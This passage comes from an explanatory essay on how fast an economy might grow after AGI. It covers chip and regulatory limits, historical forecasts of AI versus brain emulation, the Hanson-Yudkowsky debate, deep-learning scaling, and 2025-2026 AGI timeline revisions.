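Replying as djbinder to a similar objection, Binder said that chips are a small part of all physical capital and that a larger industry can make up for long waits, but that he had not investigated the problem in detail. Chips' small share of capital only partly answers the objection, because a cheap input can still delay the rest of production.

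How soon a chip shortage would begin depends mainly on how much computing a machine worker needs. By the central estimate, one H100 chip could replace about 16 workers. The 40 million H100 equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 could then replace about 650 million people, enough for several years of growth. If each machine worker needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips could replace only 6.5 million people, and the economy would have to wait for new chip factories almost from the start. In either case, a two-week doubling time would require a much faster way of making chips.

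Governments could also slow or forbid an industrial explosion. Binder expects a ban to fail eventually, because a country that allowed the robots would become far richer and more powerful than those that refused. The summary of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with him, gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation. His data include the cost of the rules that American companies followed in 2017, but not the cost of new rules aimed at robots. He also argues that companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere. That may be true of mines and steel mills, but a few governments could restrict everyone else's supply of advanced chips as long as making them depends on one supplier of lithography machines. Even ordinary permit delays would matter more in a faster-growing economy. A six-month wait lasts about half a doubling time if the economy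 doubles every year, and 13 doubling times if it doubles every two weeks.

Binder answers another objection, that nobody would want so many goods, by arguing that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for at least three doublings, or a little over three years of growth at one doubling a year. After that, growth would increasingly depend on what the owners of the machines wanted, which might be weapons, computing or more factories.

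People might also prefer better goods to more of them. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* suggests that growth may come less from extra houses and aeroplanes than from increasingly elaborate hospitals and medical equipment, which depend more on research, design and coordination than on factory capacity. AGI could do much of that work too, but some of it, such as testing a new treatment, would still take time, so people's lives might improve much more slowly than the number of factories grew.

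All of these calculations are better evidence of how fast growth could be than of how fast it will be. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because a von Neumann rate is a maximum and the calculation assumes that capable machine workers already exist. Binder argues, however, that automation need not be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, provided all the workers could move to the remaining tasks.

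Today's robots are still far from doing the other nineteen. Factories in China can already make more humanoids than customers have shown they need, according to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026). Manufacturers now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

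## Which comes first, and how expectations changed

Factories can't run without people until machines can do people's jobs. In the 2000s Hanson expected brain emulation to do this first, and AI built from scratch to take perhaps centuries longer. By 2026 AI agents were doing a large part of the research at the companies that make them, and no one had fully emulated even a worm.

### Forecasts from the 1990s

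Hardware was the easiest thing to forecast, because computers had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. Forecasters only had to decide how much computing would match a brain. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because computer-vision programs could already do some of the same work. He estimated that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so it would take

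10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

He expected a $1,000 computer to do this by about 2020, and AI to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a computer from a person in a typed conversation.

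A graphics card costing about 2,000 dollars reached roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2025. Moravec's forecast was therefore about right by his own estimate of the computing power needed, but by Kurzweil's estimate the card was 200 times too slow. If computing costs halve every two years, a factor of 200 moves the date by only 15 years. Hardware forecasts therefore tend to be close together even when the estimates behind them differ a lot, but none of them gives a date for the software.

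Moravec's figure is also 10,000 times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model that tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each connection. They estimated the computing power needed to copy the brain's parts, whereas he estimated what an efficient program would need to do the brain's work. If both estimates are about right, hardware would be cheap enough for AI about 27 years before it was cheap enough for emulation, provided someone could produce the program.

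Other forecasters gave dates without such a calculation. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030. He considered several routes, including AI, computer networks and direct links between brains and machines. Drexler told the magazine *Wired* in 1995 that he expected a molecular assembler by 2015.

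### Why emulation looked nearer

Hanson thought the software would take far longer than the hardware. In the 2004 essay that Finney forwarded, he wrote that AI had progressed slowly for decades because the programs are so hard to write. At that pace, he wrote, it could be centuries before programs did almost everything people do. He expected uploads within about half a century.

He later gave the word "centuries" some support in *The Age of Em*. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take between

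20 / 0.10 = 200 years and 20 / 0.05 = 400 years.

The question was reasonable, but the calculation assumes that each specialty keeps progressing at its own pace, so it would not account for a general method that sped them all up.

Emulation seemed more predictable because two of its three requirements, computers and brain scanners, followed measurable trends. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that both should be fast and cheap enough in a few decades. The third, models of every type of cell, might take longer. But researchers had already modelled some parts of neurons well with modest effort, and he saw no reason why the rest should be harder. He was encouraged by the Blue Brain project, which in 2006 had finished a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. Progress in AI looked less impressive. Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense, had been running for 23 years, and its staff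 had entered most of its millions of facts by hand.

The cell models turned out to be the weak step in this argument, since nobody yet knows the rules by which neurons learn. Hanson also came to expect emulation later than he had in 2004, when his date was by about 2054. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview about *The Age of Em*, he said that the three technologies would probably be good enough "within roughly a century", or by about 2116 if counted from the book's publication in 2016. He did not change the order, since the book's premise was that ems would arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind, even if ems took many centuries.

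Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the same reasoning into a simulation. Each of its 100,000 scenarios draws random values for the detail an emulation needs, the future price of computing and a computer budget of between a million and a billion dollars. Serious work on scanning begins at some point within thirty years and then takes about a decade, with a much wider range for neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

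arrival = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

If emulation arrives, it has a 50 percent chance in the model of arriving before 2064, and only a 2.4 percent chance before 2040. The middle half of the arrival dates runs from 2053 to 2080. But in 20 percent of all scenarios, computers never become good enough. When those scenarios are included, the chance of emulation reaches 50 percent only in the early 2070s.

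These results depend heavily on historical computer prices. With a different set of price data, the share of scenarios that never reach emulation rises from 20 to 51 percent, although those that do reach it get there slightly earlier. Sandberg admitted that the inputs were largely his own guesses, so his model is more useful for working out what each kind of delay would mean than for prediction. If hardware comes last, as it does in 56 percent of the scenarios, people will see emulated animals years before emulated humans. If neuroscience comes last, as it does in 35 percent, emulation could arrive suddenly, with enough computers already available to run a great many ems.

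Bostrom compared several paths in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He was confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, because it needed several technologies that nobody had developed. AI was harder to rule out, since in principle someone might write the right program on an ordinary computer. He also reported surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040.

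| Forecaster | Year | Technology | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | 1974 | Space colonies that copy themselves | Doubling from about 2014 | No one has built a colony |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Missed 2023; 2030 still open |
| Drexler | 1995 | Molecular assembler | 2015 | Chemists can place a few carbon atoms on silicon |
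| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers that match the brain | 2020s | Correct by his measure |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | The same for 1,000 dollars | About 2020 | At least 200 times too slow by his measure |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | AI that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Chatbots have passed short versions |
| Hanson | 2004 | AI software that does almost all tasks | Perhaps centuries | AI does many tasks well but still needs people |
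| Hanson | 2004 | Brain emulation | By about 2054 | Partial models of worms and flies |
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | 2008 | Advanced AI, most likely through emulation | Within a century | AI built from scratch is far ahead |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Brain emulation | 2064, if ever | Still open; learning rules unknown |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Brain emulation | Not before about 2029 | Looks correct |
| Experts Bostrom surveyed | 2014 | Human-level AI | 50 percent by 2040 | Still open; many now expect it sooner |

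The forecasts that depended on new physical machinery have done worst. Moravec did well partly because he predicted something an existing industry was already improving every year.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on design and copying

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hanson was wrong to expect brain emulation before designed machine intelligence. On a mailing list in November 2007, he asked whether engineers had ever first reproduced a useful natural ability by copying its biological parts without knowing why they worked. Cars do not imitate the biochemistry of horses, nor sonar that of bats. In 1880 a mechanical bird was probably easier to imagine than an aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought emulation had the same appeal, because people could picture copying a brain but not yet how a designed mind would work. He did not consider this evidence that a designed mind would take longer.

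Hanson replied the next day that he knew of no important biological example, and that this "should give us pause". But people often copy complicated things they do not understand if they care only about the results, as when they port old programs to new computers, record music or reverse-engineer devices. He doubted that anyone had ever really wanted to reproduce the calculations of a complex biological system before, so the lack of examples proved little.

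Hanson was right that horses are a poor comparison, since people don't buy cars to replace a horse's thinking. His own comparison to porting software has a different weakness, because neuroscientists have no manual for the brain like the one a programmer can use to look up exactly what each instruction did on the old computer.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two continued their argument in late 2008. Much of the argument was about how progress happens. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he foresaw what many of them would look like. But his team never pulled far ahead of others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded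 that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. If AI develops the same way, no single discovery will make it arrive early.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that designed them, and that an AI improving its own design would have a much stronger feedback loop. He also insisted that researchers needed to know what they were building. A summary of his post of 7 December 2008, reproduced in MinibearRex's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, describes trying to create intelligence without understanding it as a common way to fail.

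Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen after the first emulation. Hanson expected it to be very expensive, but he thought companies would soon reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude by simplifying the software and checking that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky found this much harder to believe than emulation itself. He compared it to copying a bird and then making the copy a thousand times more efficient without knowing how birds fly. He also argued that anyone who could make ems that much more efficient could upgrade them too. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would be easy.

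On today's hardware, an hour of thought by an emulated brain, or em, would cost 20 to 400 times as much as an hour of a professional's time. If engineers had to understand the brain to close that gap, they might learn enough to build AI before ems became cheap enough to affect growth. If emulation doesn't require most of the brain's detail, ems could still have come first, as Hanson expected.

### What deep learning changed

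AI researchers eventually found a way to copy human abilities without scanning a brain or fully understanding intelligence. A neural network can contain billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. To train a language model, a program shows the network some text and has it predict the next word. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. The network learns grammar, geography and arithmetic through this process, without anyone writing separate rules for them.

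The surprise was how general the result became as networks grew. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. The design was very similar, but GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. OpenAI researchers also found that a standard measure of prediction error, L, fell steadily with the computing used for training, C, if the model and its data grew too:

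L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about 11 percent. The trend held over a very wide range, so a company could spend more on chips and expect a better model.

Hanson had favoured emulation because its inputs followed trends, while progress in AI depended on programmers. With deep learning, AI progress began to follow a trend too, and it relied on the same cheap computers that he had expected emulation to need. His survey of researchers could not have detected this change, because one training method improved vision, translation and programming together.

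Hanson was right that people could reproduce complex behaviour without understanding how a brain produces it. They did it with text and images, which are much easier to collect than brain scans. Yudkowsky was right that designed AI would come first, but it needed much less theory of intelligence than he had thought. Simple networks that connect everything to everything did not scale well, so progress depended on better designs, such as networks that check every part of a picture for the same pattern. These designs helped networks learn, but researchers could use them without explaining how thinking works.

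### AI timelines in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later data raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

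Many experts lengthened their AGI timelines during 2025, then shortened them again within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October and two months later called them "alien tools" that were changing his profession. The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

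Expectations changed sharply on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose the AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

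The group's main new evidence was METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this speedup, which the group converted to a factor of 1.7 (close to 2^0.8). Even under the group's fastest forecast in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent. The group then tried several ways of projecting the date.

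| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

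The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than five independent methods would give, because several use the same METR estimate or other evidence from Anthropic. If the true speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused the same share of it, AI's effect would be only about 1.2. The group assumed the same effect for May 2026 when it tested a slower version of its model, so much of the reason for the November revision would disappear.

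*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but that many people are correcting for evidence they should have taken seriously months ago. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives that explosion a more than 50 percent chance. Their probabilities differ less than Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence next year would suggest.

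Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results help correct short-term forecasts, but 18 months is too short to test predictions about AI that does every job.

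### Growth forecasts are a separate matter

A forecaster can expect superhuman AI in 2027 and still expect ordinary growth in 2035. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often hold together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, which is the only one about growth.

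In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish" and think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast their view with forecasts from people in the AI industry.

| Forecaster | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
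|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | 100% | 1 year |

Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s without saying how many. Moll and Imas read this as one doubling a year, although two or three in the decade would also fit his words. Even the fastest of these forecasts is 26 times slower than a doubling every two weeks. Moll and Imas's own baseline would greatly increase growth in rich countries, but only to a rate close to the world economy's in the late twentieth century.

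Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect AGI very soon, but expect it to change the physical world slowly. To bring out disagreements about the speed of change, she asks people to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. They then estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who agree about when AGI will arrive may give answers as different as two and a hundred.

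More evidence about AI may not settle this. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they held different beliefs before they started thinking about AI.

Hanson's growth forecasts never depended on his dates for emulation. He noted that animal brains had doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, while the industrial economy had so far doubled ten times. If it also doubles 16 times, the next mode should begin by around 2075. Because this estimate relies on a single earlier case, it is weak evidence for any particular decade. AI could overtake people in the 2020s, decades earlier than he expected, without proving his growth date wrong.

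Hanson also sketched in his 2004 essay how a change in growth might look to people living through it. In his example, the world economy grows 6 percent a year in 2039 and 2040. The increase in 2041 is no larger than a normal fluctuation, but growth reaches a noticeable 8 percent in 2042, then 14, 50, 150 and finally 500 percent in 2046. Output rises almost 28-fold in those last five years. That is nearly five doublings, more than half the number Hanson credits to the whole farming era. He chose the years only for illustration, but the example shows why a forecast of rapid growth could look wrong until very shortly before it came true.

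### How one technology could bring the others

AI and brain emulation would both raise growth by letting an economy accumulate skilled labour, so once either can do nearly every job cheaply, the other adds much less. Molecular nanotechnology and space industry would instead supply faster equipment and more energy and materials, which an economy full of machine workers would need.

Emulation research could have led to AI even if Hanson had been right about the order. Scanning and modelling a brain would teach researchers much about how it works, and they might use that knowledge to design AI before they could complete an emulation. Bostrom called this kind of link a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to produce the other.

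Finished emulations could do the same. In a comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman asked when AI would enter Hanson's scenario. He imagined ems that could study for a hundred years in eight hours, split into a million copies and examine working brains in complete detail. He thought they could surely build superhuman AI within a month, so emulation would come first but soon be overtaken. He expected fully automated nanotechnology to follow, with factories spreading through the solar system and perhaps doubling in much less than a week.

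Shulman's speeds are far beyond current hardware. To do a hundred years of thinking in eight hours, an em would have to run roughly 110,000 times as fast as a person. On today's chips it could run about five times as fast, so the same thinking would take 20 years. The world's present stock of AI chips could run only about 2,000 ems. Early ems would therefore help AI research much less than he supposed, though better hardware could change that.

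Because AI is ahead, it now mostly helps the other technologies develop, rather than the reverse. AI already traces neurons for brain maps and designs new proteins, and AGI might complete the first human emulation in a year or so if the experiments went well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* places both a technology explosion and an industrial explosion after AI that matches human thinking. Space industry could result from the same process, since robots that can run mines and factories on Earth would remove the need to send workers into space.

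But better AI does not eliminate the physical work. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) argues that people should think harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light. AI could design one long before anyone had enough mines, factories and launchers to build it.

If the cause of the next growth mode is whichever technology arrives first and makes the rest possible, AI is now the obvious choice. If AI arrives first and then invents molecular manufacturing, it would be odd to attribute the growth to manufacturing alone.

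The other answer is that the cause is whatever sets the economy's final doubling time. AI running today's kinds of factories might bring the doubling time down to about a year, but two weeks would require equipment much quicker to build. By this standard, molecular nanotechnology or some other fast way of making things would be the cause of a two-week mode, even if AI had invented it. If growth settled at one doubling a year instead, AI would be the cause under both answers.

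The choice between the two answers depends partly on how long the economy would stay at the intermediate speed. In Hanson's fit, farming lasted 7.6 doublings and foraging 8.9. If an AI-run economy doubled once a year for eight or nine years before faster equipment arrived, that period would arguably count as a growth mode of its own. If the equipment came after only two years, the period would look more like part of the transition to a faster mode. Hanson made a similar choice when he left the 58-year mode out of his preferred fit. He also admitted in 2004 that nobody knew exactly what had caused the earlier changes in growth.
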